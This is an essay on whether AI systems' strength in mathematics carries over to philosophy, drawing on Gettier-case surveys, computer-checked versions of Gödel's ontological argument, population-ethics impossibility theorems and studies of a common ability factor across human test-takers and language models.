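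The small sample can't fully explain the original result, though people often blame it. If 85 per cent of East Asian students at Rutgers would have given the standard answer, the chance that ten or fewer out of 23 would do so is below 1 in 100,000. The students or the way they took the survey probably differed in some way nobody has identified. Still, several larger, later studies outweigh the original one.

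These students all answered in English at Western universities. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages for *Gettier Across Cultures*. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) then extended this to 24 places and 17 languages in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. Of 2,838 people, they analysed the answers of 2,230 who had understood the story and didn't think its main character's belief was unjustified.

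In that story Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home. He phones a hospital, which tells him it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes out. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. When people had to choose between "he knew that his wife was hospitalized" and "he thought he knew, but he did not actually know", about 70 to 90 per cent chose the second in 23 of the 24 places. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too few to show much.

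The results were less clear when the researchers simply asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. Most participants in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said he did. The researchers think this is because people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", a reading that the longer question rules out. This explanation has some independent support, since Machery and colleagues had noticed that the usual Bengali word for "know" doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing. But the longer question also suggests a difference between thinking you know and knowing, which some people might not have considered otherwise.

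People who reflected more gave the standard answer more often. Machery and colleagues gave everyone three short puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. The odds of saying that Paul didn't know were two to three times as high for people who solved all three as for people who solved none. So philosophers might be more reliable than the public about such cases because they think harder. But conscientious people were less likely to give the standard answer, and it's hard to see why philosophers should ignore them.

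The largest study of Gettier cases is *Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), which had 4,724 participants in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to say that someone knew something in an ordinary case than in a Gettier case. The effect was smallest for a story about a genuine object among fakes, like Henry's barn, which is also the kind of case philosophers disagree about most.

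People in most cultures seem to share Gettier's intuition, at least for some stories. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, used a similar case, in which a traveller sees a mirage, walks towards it and finds real water hidden under a rock. This agreement doesn't extend to every philosophical intuition. Machery and Stich argue in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, published on Daily Nous, that the wider literature shows significant variation between groups.

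Even an intuition that everyone shares can be wrong. *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* describes a story in which Sam hears on the radio that a chemical may have got into the reservoir and might poison crops, then pumps the water to some farms. The crops die, but the water contained no such chemical, and a fungus in the pump killed them. English speakers tended to agree that Sam knew the crops would die. In a version where the chemical might have helped the crops and the fungus did help them, they tended to deny that Sam knew the crops would thrive. Koreans showed the same pattern. Sam's evidence is equally good in both versions, so either knowledge depends on whether the outcome is harmful, which would be surprising, or people in both groups make the same mistake.

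### What are an AI system's intuitions worth?

Language models get most of their intuitions from human text. Bentham's Bulldog notes that current models classify pointless, intense pain as bad, and expects future models to pick up many other human intuitions. But their training data also includes Gettier's paper and thousands of discussions of it, so a model's answer that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case mostly repeats what philosophers wrote. It shouldn't be counted as separate evidence, just as errors shared by different models shouldn't be.

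How much that matters depends on what the question is about. If you want to know what people mean by "knowledge", human text is the right evidence, and a model that has read billions of pages could be a better guide than 23 students. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that some philosophical questions, such as whether God exists, aren't about our attitudes. On these, an intuition the model learned from human text is no better as evidence than the human one. It may be worse if the model has also learned our mistakes, as it could from people who judge whether Sam knows something by the harm he does.

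Bentham's Bulldog is still fairly optimistic, because people seem to know things they can't verify. For example, we know that stars don't stop existing once they are too far away for us ever to see again. If our starting points are good enough for that, a system that copied them could know such things too. That seems right, but nearly everyone agrees about the stars, while human starting points conflict on the harder questions.

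Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that some questions may have no correct answer apart from human ways of thinking. Suppose we want to know whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Our moral concepts developed around more familiar cases, and people could extend them to this one in several ways. Perhaps none of these ways is objectively right, but we may still want the concepts extended in our way, which we can't fully describe. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do *human-like philosophy*, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection.

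This would weaken the inference from mathematics. Carlsmith thinks all rational beings might converge on similar mathematics, so a system could learn it without learning much about us. Learning to do ethics might be more like growing up in a culture. He divides the task into *capability*, being able to do human-like philosophy, and *disposition*, actually doing it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to eventually have the capability, and worries more about the disposition. If he is right, success in mathematics might be good evidence that a system could work out what we would conclude about the pigs, but it would be weak evidence that the system would reason that way when left to itself.

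Mathematicians can also correct a system's intuitions in a way that philosophers can't. They can train a model by reinforcement learning with a proof checker, so that over millions of attempts it comes to favor the hunches that lead to proofs. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* contrasts philosophy even with forecasting, where we can't yet check predictions about the distant future but can score forecasters on short-term questions. We never get that kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. We can observe which views philosophers come to agree on, but that doesn't show whether the views are right.

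Better reasoning may not make up for this. Bentham's Bulldog worried that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs coherent. Two AI systems could reason flawlessly about the surgeon and still disagree. One might reject utilitarianism because it gives more weight to intuitions about cases, while the other might give more weight to simple principles, conclude that the surgeon should kill the patient, and explain away the intuition. Both would have consistent beliefs, and a proof assistant would detect no errors in either set. If their starting points are wrong, more intelligence might only make them better at defending their conclusions.

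AI systems might have better starting points than ours in some respects. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and that a superintelligent system wouldn't have this bias. But it might be unable to appreciate other things, such as what is bad about pain, which it might have to take our word for if it had never felt any.

To test whether a model has intuitions of its own, we could train it only on text from before 1963 and then describe Smith and the coins. The model could not have read Gettier, but it might have read Russell, who in 1912 described a man who believes that the late prime minister's surname began with B. The man thinks the late prime minister was Arthur Balfour, but his belief about the initial is true because it was Henry Campbell-Bannerman. Russell said that this isn't knowledge, since the man inferred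 it from something false. Because a model could have learned the intuition from Russell, a better test would be whether it noticed, without a hint, that such a case also refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which took philosophers another fifty years to notice.

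## Gödel's argument for God, checked by computer

Some philosophical arguments are precise enough for a computer to check, much as Lean checks a proof. If AI success in mathematics predicts success anywhere in philosophy, it should do so for these arguments. The best-known example is Kurt Gödel's argument that God exists. In spring 1970 Gödel asked the logician Dana Scott, in confidence, to keep some notes on it in case he died. Scott soon presented a slightly altered version in a seminar as an amusing use of logic. He is still embarrassed about having done so, according to *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025).

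The argument goes back to Anselm, who in the eleventh century defined God as a being so great that we can conceive of nothing greater. He reasoned that such a being would be greater if it existed, so it must exist. Leibniz objected that this assumes such a being is possible, and Gödel set out to prove that it is.

### The argument in words and symbols

Gödel took the notion of a *positive* property as basic. He said little about which properties are positive and instead gave axioms about them. The table shows Scott's version, in which P(φ) means that the property φ is positive, ¬φ is the property of lacking φ, and □ means "necessarily", or true in every possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could have been.

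| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) |
| Axiom 2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ) |
| Definition 1 | A Godlike being has every positive property | G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x)) |
| Axiom 3 | Being Godlike is positive | P(G) |
| Axiom 4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
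| Definition 2 | An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its properties | Ess(φ, x) ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀z(φ(z) → ψ(z))) |
| Definition 3 | A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence | N(x) ↔ ∀φ(Ess(φ, x) → □∃z φ(z)) |
| Axiom 5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(N) |

The first step is to show that a Godlike being is possible. Suppose nothing could have some property φ. Then "everything with φ lacks φ" is true in every possible world, because no world contains anything with φ to refute it. So φ necessarily implies its own negation. If φ were positive, Axiom 2 would make its negation positive too, which Axiom 1 forbids. Therefore, something could have any given positive property. Being Godlike is positive, so a Godlike being is possible.

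Suppose that x is Godlike and has some property ψ. Then ψ must be positive, since otherwise its negation would be, and x would have the negation instead. By Axiom 4, ψ is positive in every world, so every Godlike being in every world has it. That makes being Godlike an essence of x. Necessary existence is positive, so x has that too, which means there must be a Godlike being. So if there is a Godlike being in one possible world, there is one in all of them, including ours.

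### What the provers found

Starting in 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo tested this argument with automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules and are much older than language models. *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014) reported that Scott's version is valid. The prover Leo-II took a tenth of a second to show that, for each positive property, something could have it. None of the provers could derive the final conclusion directly from the axioms, so the researchers supplied the intermediate steps. Newer provers can derive it unaided.

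Scott's axioms are also consistent. Nitpick, a program that looks for small structures in which a set of axioms is true, found one for them with a single possible world containing a single thing.

People had usually studied the argument in a strong logic called S5, and some philosophers rejected the argument for that reason. The provers showed that a weaker logic, KB, is enough for the last step. Logicians often treat possibility as relative, so that one world can be possible from the standpoint of another. KB requires only that this relation be symmetric, meaning that if world v is possible from world w, then w is possible from v. Suppose a world with a Godlike being is possible from ours. That being's existence is necessary there, so every world possible from there contains a Godlike being, and by symmetry ours is one of those worlds.

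Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo concluded that the criticism of S5 was "provably pointless". That seems too strong, because a critic of S5 may object to symmetry itself. Benzmüller and Scott report that Nitpick found counterexamples to Scott's conclusion in S4, another common logic, which doesn't include symmetry.

The most surprising result was that the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript contradict one another, so they can be used to prove that God doesn't exist as well as that God does. The problem is that Definition 2 in the manuscript omits the requirement that a thing has its essence. Nothing could be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself necessarily implies every property. Without the missing requirement, that makes it an essence of everything. By Axiom 5 and the first step of the argument, something could have necessary existence. If something did, there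 would have to be something with each of its essences, including something different from itself, which is impossible.

Leo-II found this contradiction in 2013, when the argument had been circulating for about forty years. It did so partly by trying out "different from itself" as a property, which Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) call blind guessing in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that the researchers then took a long time to understand its proof. The philosopher Robert Adams had already noticed that a property nothing could have would be an essence of everything, with unwelcome consequences, but he hadn't said that the axioms were inconsistent.

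How much this matters is debatable. In a 2022 mailing-list discussion titled *Odifreddi: Gödel's proof of the existence of God*, Timothy Chow called the problem "a minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had found it before Leo-II. Both points are fair. Scott had added the missing requirement in 1970 because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction, and Gödel had included it in earlier notes.

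### Everything true becomes necessary

The provers also confirmed an objection that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had raised decades earlier. Scott's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, which logicians call *modal collapse*. If it is raining in Cardiff, the Godlike being has the property of being such that it is raining in Cardiff. Being Godlike is its essence, so every Godlike being in every possible world has that property. Since every possible world contains a Godlike being, it is raining in Cardiff in all of them. The same argument applies to anything a person does, so some people take the result to rule out free will. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have wanted this consequence, but most people who like the argument have tried to avoid it.

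C. Anthony Anderson avoided the collapse by giving up half of Axiom 1, so that a property and its negation can both fail to be positive, and changing the definitions to match. The property of being such that it is raining in Cardiff can then be neutral. But Anderson's version allows several Godlike beings that differ only in neutral properties, which is a problem for monotheists. Melvin Fitting's version instead applies "positive" to sets of individuals, so calling honesty positive means that the set of individuals who are in fact honest is positive. Computers confirmed that both versions are valid and avoid the collapse.

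Mathematicians and philosophers still argue about the cause of modal collapse. In 2026 Piergiorgio Odifreddi and a co-author, Gomes, claimed that it is unavoidable in any theory where the positive properties form an ultrafilter (here, roughly, a complete and coherent set of properties) and being Godlike means having them all. Benzmüller's *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) refutes this with a model containing two possible worlds and one individual. The positive properties in each world are those the individual has there. If it rains only in the second world, the property of being such that it is raining is positive only there. The individual is Godlike in both worlds, but the rain isn't necessary, so modal collapse doesn't occur. Adding Axiom 4, which requires the positive properties to be the same in every world, brings the collapse back. Nitpick found the example, Benzmüller proved in the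 proof assistant Isabelle that it works, and Claude helped with the formal code.

### Why this doesn't settle whether God exists

A prover treats "positive" as a meaningless symbol that obeys the axioms. In Nitpick's one-world structure, the single thing could be a pebble. If "positive" describes any property the pebble has, all of Scott's axioms are true and the pebble is Godlike. In a similar argument about evil, Benzmüller and Scott replace "positive" with "negative" in the axioms, which lets you prove that a being with every negative property necessarily exists. This being has exactly the same properties as Gödel's God. To learn anything about God from the proof, you need to know what "positive" means and why properties of that kind obey the axioms.

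Axiom 3 is especially doubtful. Gödel derived it from the claim that any combination of positive properties is positive. But suppose perfect justice and perfect mercy are both positive and no being could have both. Their combination then can't be positive, because each positive property must be one that something could have. Someone who suspects that God's perfections conflict will therefore reject the claim, and no theorem prover can show that they don't conflict.

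Computers can still help people see which premises they would have to accept. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller (2022) describes a much simpler version of the argument that he found by experimenting with the provers. It has three premises: being different from oneself is not positive, whatever a positive property implies is positive, and being Godlike is positive. Here, one property implies another if everything that has the first also has the second. If there were no Godlike being, being Godlike would imply every property, including being different from oneself, which would then be positive. That contradicts the first premise, so there is a Godlike being.

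This is valid, but a shorter proof can make an argument less persuasive by making its weakest premise easier to find. Here an atheist should reject the second premise. If all perfectly honest people happened to have brown eyes, and perfect honesty is positive, that premise would make having brown eyes positive too. The premise was plausible in Scott's version because it covered only what a positive property *necessarily* implies.

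### An impossibility theorem about populations

Proofs have probably done more for ethics than for the existence of God. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about what makes one population better than another. One of them shows that these four conditions can't all be true:

- Some population of people with wonderful lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
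- Making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make it worse.
- If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for all of them to be equally well off at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.

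Suppose a wonderful life has a value of 100 and lives barely worth living have values of 1, 2 or 3. By the first condition, some population of wonderful lives, say a million people at 100, is at least as good as any population at 3. Now suppose we raise all million to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. By the third condition, if we add enough people, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2. If only the total mattered, 99 million extra people would be enough. By the fourth condition, it would be better still for everyone to be at 3. But by the first condition, the original million at 100 are at least as good as that population at 3. So they are better than the population we got by improving their lives and adding worthwhile ones, which contradicts the second condition.

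A proof assistant could check this easily, and hardly anyone disputes such proofs. Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. Total utilitarians reject the first condition and accept what Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that for any number of wonderful lives, a big enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Average utilitarians reject the second, because the extra people bring down the average. You could also reject the third and say that a loss to the best-off can matter more than gains to any number of others. The proof also assumes that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which a few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have questioned.

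Philosophers did learn from these theorems that no theory satisfies all the conditions, and some have become more willing to accept a conclusion they once thought absurd. In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory of population ethics needn't avoid the repugnant conclusion to be worth considering. But the theorem is equally compatible with keeping the first condition and rejecting another.

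Michael Dickens has proposed that AI systems write proofs like this. He expects AI to be fairly bad at most philosophy, because we don't know how to train it or judge the results, but thinks proofs are an exception. The mathematics is usually easier than what undergraduates do, and the hard part is finding a set of plausible axioms with a surprising consequence. An AI system could try many sets quickly.

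Dickens tried this in three short sessions with Claude. One proof showed that being uncertain about which moral theory is right doesn't avoid Arrhenius's result, which Dickens found mildly interesting but fairly obvious. In another, the conclusion followed almost directly from a definition. The last showed that no AI agent could satisfy five reasonable-looking conditions, but this was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Three quick attempts are weak evidence, and a system that wrote thousands of proofs and discarded the dull ones might do better. But it would need some way to recognise the dull ones, and Lean wouldn't help with that, because it would have accepted a correct version of any of the three.

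### Formalising philosophy at scale

Strohmaier, writing in October 2026, thinks AI systems could do this sort of work across much of philosophy. He assumes no better AI than the leading companies already have. He argues that questions in different areas of philosophy depend on one another, so a person who works on one debate will miss relevant claims in others. Large numbers of AI agents could find those claims, formalize published theories and use tools to construct counterexamples. They would need only modest originality, and it wouldn't matter that they write badly. Since there are always more counterexamples to try, he thinks those who can pay for more computing will get better results, and he expects philosophy to become "capital-intensive".

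There is already a small example of what he has in mind. The philosopher Edward Zalta has a theory of abstract objects that distinguishes having a property from *encoding* it. Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective, but no such detective exists. Encoding a property that you don't have is itself a property. If an abstract object encodes only that property, then it has the property if and only if it doesn't, much as in Russell's paradox. Zalta had written rules to exclude such properties, but Daniel Kirchner's computer studies showed that they could get back in through descriptions of objects. Kirchner and colleagues explain that Zalta's theory now allows the troublesome expressions but treats them as referring to nothing. The computer check led Zalta to change his theory, although Kirchner first had to spend a great deal of effort putting it into Isabelle.

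Language models should greatly reduce that effort, but they may help less with interpretation. Gödel's manuscript is about as precise as philosophy gets, yet people who formalise it still have to choose a logic, decide whether the same things exist in every world, and settle what "positive" applies to. The modal collapse depends partly on those choices. If a less formal theory has ten key terms with two reasonable readings each, it has 1,024 possible formal versions. AI agents could test all of them, which no philosopher would do by hand. But if 900 are inconsistent, the theory's author can say that she meant one of the other 124, and someone then has to judge whether that version is still interesting.

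Strohmaier accepts that his proposal suits some areas better than others, and considers decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising. Elsewhere he expects AI systems to work out which combinations of views are stable once people have considered all the objections. That would be useful, but more than one combination may be stable, as in the case of the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five.

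Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to build something more general. In their 2023 paper, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, they imagined tools that would translate ordinary arguments into logic and work out the consequences of thousands of philosophical claims at once. One benefit would be catching arguments that use a word in two senses. They deliberately left aside systems that do the core philosophical work themselves, which Clay now thinks was too cautious.

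Their prototype, Pensatura, has AI look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and keeps the results for later inquiries. It records each argument's premises and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion, so that people can challenge either. If an argument is formal enough, Pensatura checks it in Lean. It processes about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day but has no philosophical discovery on record so far.

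Pensatura's first subject is philosophical questions about AI research. Clay gives the example of a laboratory deciding how much authority to give an AI system that helped design the tests used to assess it. Lean could confirm that the system deserves a certain amount of authority *if* the tests are reliable and a certain level of risk is acceptable, but the laboratory mostly needs to know whether those two premises are true. Keeping a clear record of which premises a decision depends on would still improve on how people usually argue.

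### How much of philosophy is like this?

A philosophically trained reader who replied to Dickens guessed that perhaps a tenth of papers in analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments, contain some kind of proof. You can write almost any other argument as a proof too, but it will usually be very short. For example, the argument that determinism rules out free will takes a few lines of logic, and philosophers disagree about its premises.

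In this formal part of philosophy, success in mathematics is good evidence that an AI system can work out what follows from given axioms, though that was seldom the hardest part of the work. Leo-II found the contradiction in Gödel's manuscript when it still couldn't prove Scott's final theorem from the axioms in one go. A far stronger prover will find deeper contradictions and longer proofs, which should help most in fields like decision theory, where theories have consequences that people haven't worked out. It will help less with results like Arrhenius's theorem, where the proof is short and the achievement was finding conditions that nearly everyone wants to keep.

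The same reader had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, even the parts most like mathematics, such as inventing proofs and working out what a view implies. Newer models may well do better at some of this. The reader suggested that models struggle because they learn from text that contains little bad mathematical reasoning but an enormous amount of bad philosophical reasoning. If that is right, a model could have the skill it needs but fail to use it when a question sounds philosophical.

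## Mathematicians who became philosophers

Language models may be bad at formal philosophy because of their training data, but mathematics and philosophy could still depend on the same talent. A few of the best philosophers were also first-rate mathematicians. If one talent made them good at both, an AI system that has shown this talent in mathematics may well have it for philosophy too.

### Leibniz, Putnam and Kripke

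Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, whose objection to Anselm's argument Gödel tried to answer, invented calculus independently of Newton and published it first, in 1684. Mathematicians still use his notation. As a philosopher, he held that everything has a sufficient reason, or complete explanation, which made it hard for him to show how anything could have been otherwise.

Leibniz used mathematics to explain how some truths could be contingent. He drew on a procedure in which you divide the longer of two lengths by the shorter, then the shorter by the remainder, and so on. With lengths of 21 and 6, the procedure stops because the first remainder is 3, which divides 6 exactly, but with the diagonal and side of a square it never stops. Leibniz thought necessary truths were like the first pair because they can be fully explained in finitely many steps. The explanation of a contingent truth, such as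 "Caesar crossed the Rubicon", would never end, and only God could grasp all of it. This is ingenious, but the mathematics supplies only an analogy. Making an explanation infinitely long doesn't obviously make it any more possible for Caesar not to have crossed.

Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) worked on the sort of limits Turing had discovered. In 1900 David Hilbert had asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but 2x = 2y + 1 has none, because one side is even and the other odd. Putnam and Martin Davis wanted to show that no such method exists, by turning any computer program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. In 1959 they did this for equations that allow unknowns as exponents, but had to assume that the primes contain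 evenly spaced sequences of every length, which Green and Tao proved only in 2004. Julia Robinson removed the need for this assumption, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 by eliminating the unknown exponents.

Putnam used an idea from mathematical logic, the Turing machine, in his philosophy of mind. Some philosophers at the time identified pain with a particular state of the human brain. Putnam objected that an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different brain. He suggested that pain is more like a state in a Turing machine's table. Such a state is defined by what leads to it and what it leads to, so machines made of different materials can be in the same state. Putnam used Turing's concept but none of his theorems, and he later gave up this view of pain.

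Another of Putnam's famous arguments uses no mathematics. He imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if everything in their heads is the same as in ours. He concluded that what is in people's heads doesn't determine what their words mean.

At 18, Saul Kripke (1940–2022) published a proof that a standard system of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, is complete, meaning it can prove every formula that is true in all the relevant structures. He then developed the idea that one world can be possible from the standpoint of another, which the computer studies of Gödel's argument relied on. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, he argued that some truths are necessary but not a priori.

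His best-known example is that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. Astronomers had to discover by observation that both are the planet Venus. But Hesperus is necessarily identical to Hesperus. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so Phosphorus is necessarily identical to Hesperus too.

Ruth Barcan Marcus had proved a formal version of this in 1947. Kripke mainly added an argument, using imagined cases, that ordinary names work in the way the proof requires. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt proved the theorem that made Gödel famous, and Gödel stole it. If "Gödel" just meant "whoever proved that theorem", people who use the name would have been talking about Schmidt all along. But it seems clear that they would have been talking about Gödel. Kripke wrote that *Naming and Necessity* grew out of his formal work, so mathematics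 may well have helped him find the view, but people accepted it mostly because of the imagined cases.

The most influential philosophy by these three people contains no difficult mathematics, so they weren't just applying their theorems to a new subject. This is mild evidence that the same talent helps in both mathematics and philosophy.

Others were outstanding at mathematics but not at philosophy. Leonhard Euler also wrote philosophy, including an attack on Leibniz's theory that the world consists of simple, mind-like substances. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert complained in a letter that Euler was worse at metaphysics than the youngest schoolboy. This was unfair, since Kant took Euler's views on space seriously, but few philosophers read Euler now. L. E. J. Brouwer proved some of the basic theorems of topology and also wrote *Life, Art and Mysticism*, which philosophers mostly ignore.

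By contrast, David Hume is not known for any theorems. Derek Parfit studied history at university and arrived at the repugnant conclusion by thinking about cases. Arrhenius later proved the impossibility theorems.

### What a list of names leaves out

Adding more names to either list wouldn't teach you much, because neither list shows how many people the names were drawn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 has the ability to do excellent mathematics, one in 1,000 has the ability to do excellent philosophy, and the two abilities are unrelated. Among 100 million people, you would still expect 100 to have both. To find out whether the abilities go together, you would need to know what share of the 100,000 excellent mathematicians were also excellent at philosophy, which you can't work out from a dozen famous examples. If the share was one in 1,000, as in the rest of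 the population, the abilities would be unrelated.

Fame also biases the list toward people who succeeded in both fields. People retell Leibniz's life partly because the combination is striking, while a good mathematician who wrote mediocre philosophy is remembered, if at all, as a mathematician. Leibniz also lived when a scholar could still contribute to most subjects, whereas someone with his abilities today would probably have to choose one by age 25.

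Mathematicians who take up philosophy also tend to choose the philosophy of mathematics or logic. Frege did, and so did Putnam's student George Boolos, who wrote his doctoral thesis on set theory and later worked on Frege's account of number. Knowing mathematics helps with these subjects, much as knowing biology helps a philosopher of biology, so their success is little evidence of whether they would have been good at ethics. Putnam's argument about water is better evidence of a wider talent than his work on the philosophy of mathematics.

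### Test scores and gifted children

ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants, publishes average scores by the field people intend to study. These averages cover July 2021 to June 2024 and are on a scale from 130 to 170.

| Intended field | People (approx.) | Verbal | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 940 | 160 | 156 |
| Mathematical sciences | 14,300 | 154 | 165 |
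| Physics and astronomy | 4,000 | 155 | 162 |
| English | 1,450 | 156 | 152 |
| History | 1,500 | 156 | 150 |

About 62 per cent of the mathematicians scored 165 or more on the quantitative section, compared with 20 per cent of the philosophers. On the verbal section, 29 per cent of the philosophers scored that high, compared with 10 per cent of the mathematicians. In ETS's complete table for 2020 to 2023, philosophy had the highest average verbal score of any field, and mathematical sciences had the highest average quantitative score.

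This difference in scores is weaker evidence of two separate talents than it seems. If people choose the field that suits their stronger ability, the averages will differ in this way even when the abilities are closely related. Many mathematics applicants also take the verbal section in a second language. Philosophy applicants did better on the quantitative section than applicants in English or history, which suggests some connection between the abilities. The test doesn't measure excellence in either field, since the quantitative section covers school mathematics and the verbal section mostly tests reading.

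Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, followed 649,511 undergraduates at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57 per cent higher odds of majoring in philosophy. Their mathematics scores made no significant difference.

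Prinzing and Vazquez then compared students' later test scores, adjusting for their SAT results. Philosophy ranked first of 57 majors on the verbal GRE and on the law school admission test, which largely tests logic, but only 30th on the quantitative GRE. So studying philosophy may improve logical reasoning without improving mathematical ability. However, students chose their own majors and the SAT has no logic section, so some of the philosophy majors may have been better at logic from the start.

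The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed people for much longer. Julian Stanley founded it in 1971, mainly to find and develop scientific talent, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2006), who later led it. It covers more than 5,000 people in five groups (*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*). Four of the groups took the SAT at about age 12. The test is meant for much older students, so it can distinguish between very able children who would all get full marks on an ordinary school test.

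David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow distinguished a child's *level*, the sum of the mathematics and verbal scores, from the child's *tilt*, the difference between them. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of one person who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal reasoning and another who scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200, but their levels are 1,400 and 800.

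According to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007), Lubinski, Benbow and their student Gregory Park looked at what 2,409 of these people had achieved 25 years after scoring in the top 1 per cent at age 13. Park's *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* found that level helped to predict whether someone had notable creative achievements, while tilt predicted the area. People with a mathematical tilt were more likely to hold patents or university posts in science, and those with a verbal tilt were more likely to have published novels or to hold posts in the humanities.

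That is roughly what you would expect if people have a general ability and also particular strengths. But tilt may partly reflect what people enjoy. A child in the top 1 per cent with a mathematical tilt might have made an excellent philosopher but preferred physics. The results also group philosophy with the rest of the humanities, and a talent for writing novels may not be much like a talent for philosophy.

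Even if mathematical and philosophical ability are strongly correlated, many people could excel at only one of them. Suppose that both abilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7. Someone who is better at mathematics than exactly 999 in 1,000 people would on average be in about the top 1.5 per cent at philosophy. The chance that this person is also in the top one in 1,000 at philosophy would be about 10 per cent, which is a hundred times the chance for a random person.

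### Does the correlation hold in AI?

Human abilities develop under fairly similar conditions. Everyone has the same kind of brain, and good health and good teaching tend to help a child in every subject. By the time people become mathematicians, they have also spent years arguing about what is fair and what other people meant.

Developers can build an AI system that does mathematics but lacks the broad knowledge of a human mathematician. AlphaProof can solve problems from the mathematical olympiad but can't discuss Newcomb's problem. A general model such as Claude is more like a person, because it learns from text on nearly every subject before its developers train it on mathematics. But they can still use the later training to improve one skill far more than the others.

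Researchers have looked for a *common factor* across models, a single underlying score that would explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the results of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark was closely related to it.

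*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor, using 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. But scores on a programming test barely correlated (0.04) with scores on a hard test of general knowledge. This may be due to chance, because the study included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

Earlier results were less clear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models that found three separate factors, one of which covered reasoning, including mathematical reasoning. Another study found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. Model size explained only about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

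Models that do well on one standard test usually do well on others. But the correlation can come from comparing weak models with strong ones. Suppose ten old models all score around 20 in both mathematics and philosophy, ten new ones score around 70 in both, and the small differences within each group are random. Across all twenty models, the correlation would be close to 1. But among the ten new models, those that were better at mathematics would not tend to be better at philosophy.

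The overall correlation is a reason to expect the next generation of models to be better at both mathematics and philosophy, as long as developers improve them in ways that help with everything, such as training larger models on more text. It is much weaker evidence about what happens if developers put most of their additional effort into training on problems with checkable answers. Finding out would require comparing models that differ mainly in how much of that training they had.

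None of these studies includes a separate test of philosophical argument. The closest test in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects include philosophy and moral disputes. It has an answer key, so a model can do well on those questions by recalling what Kant thought. The common factor therefore covers checkable questions, and whether it extends to conceptual ones depends on how people who know philosophy rate models' arguments.

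## Expert-rated arguments: does training on mathematics carry over?

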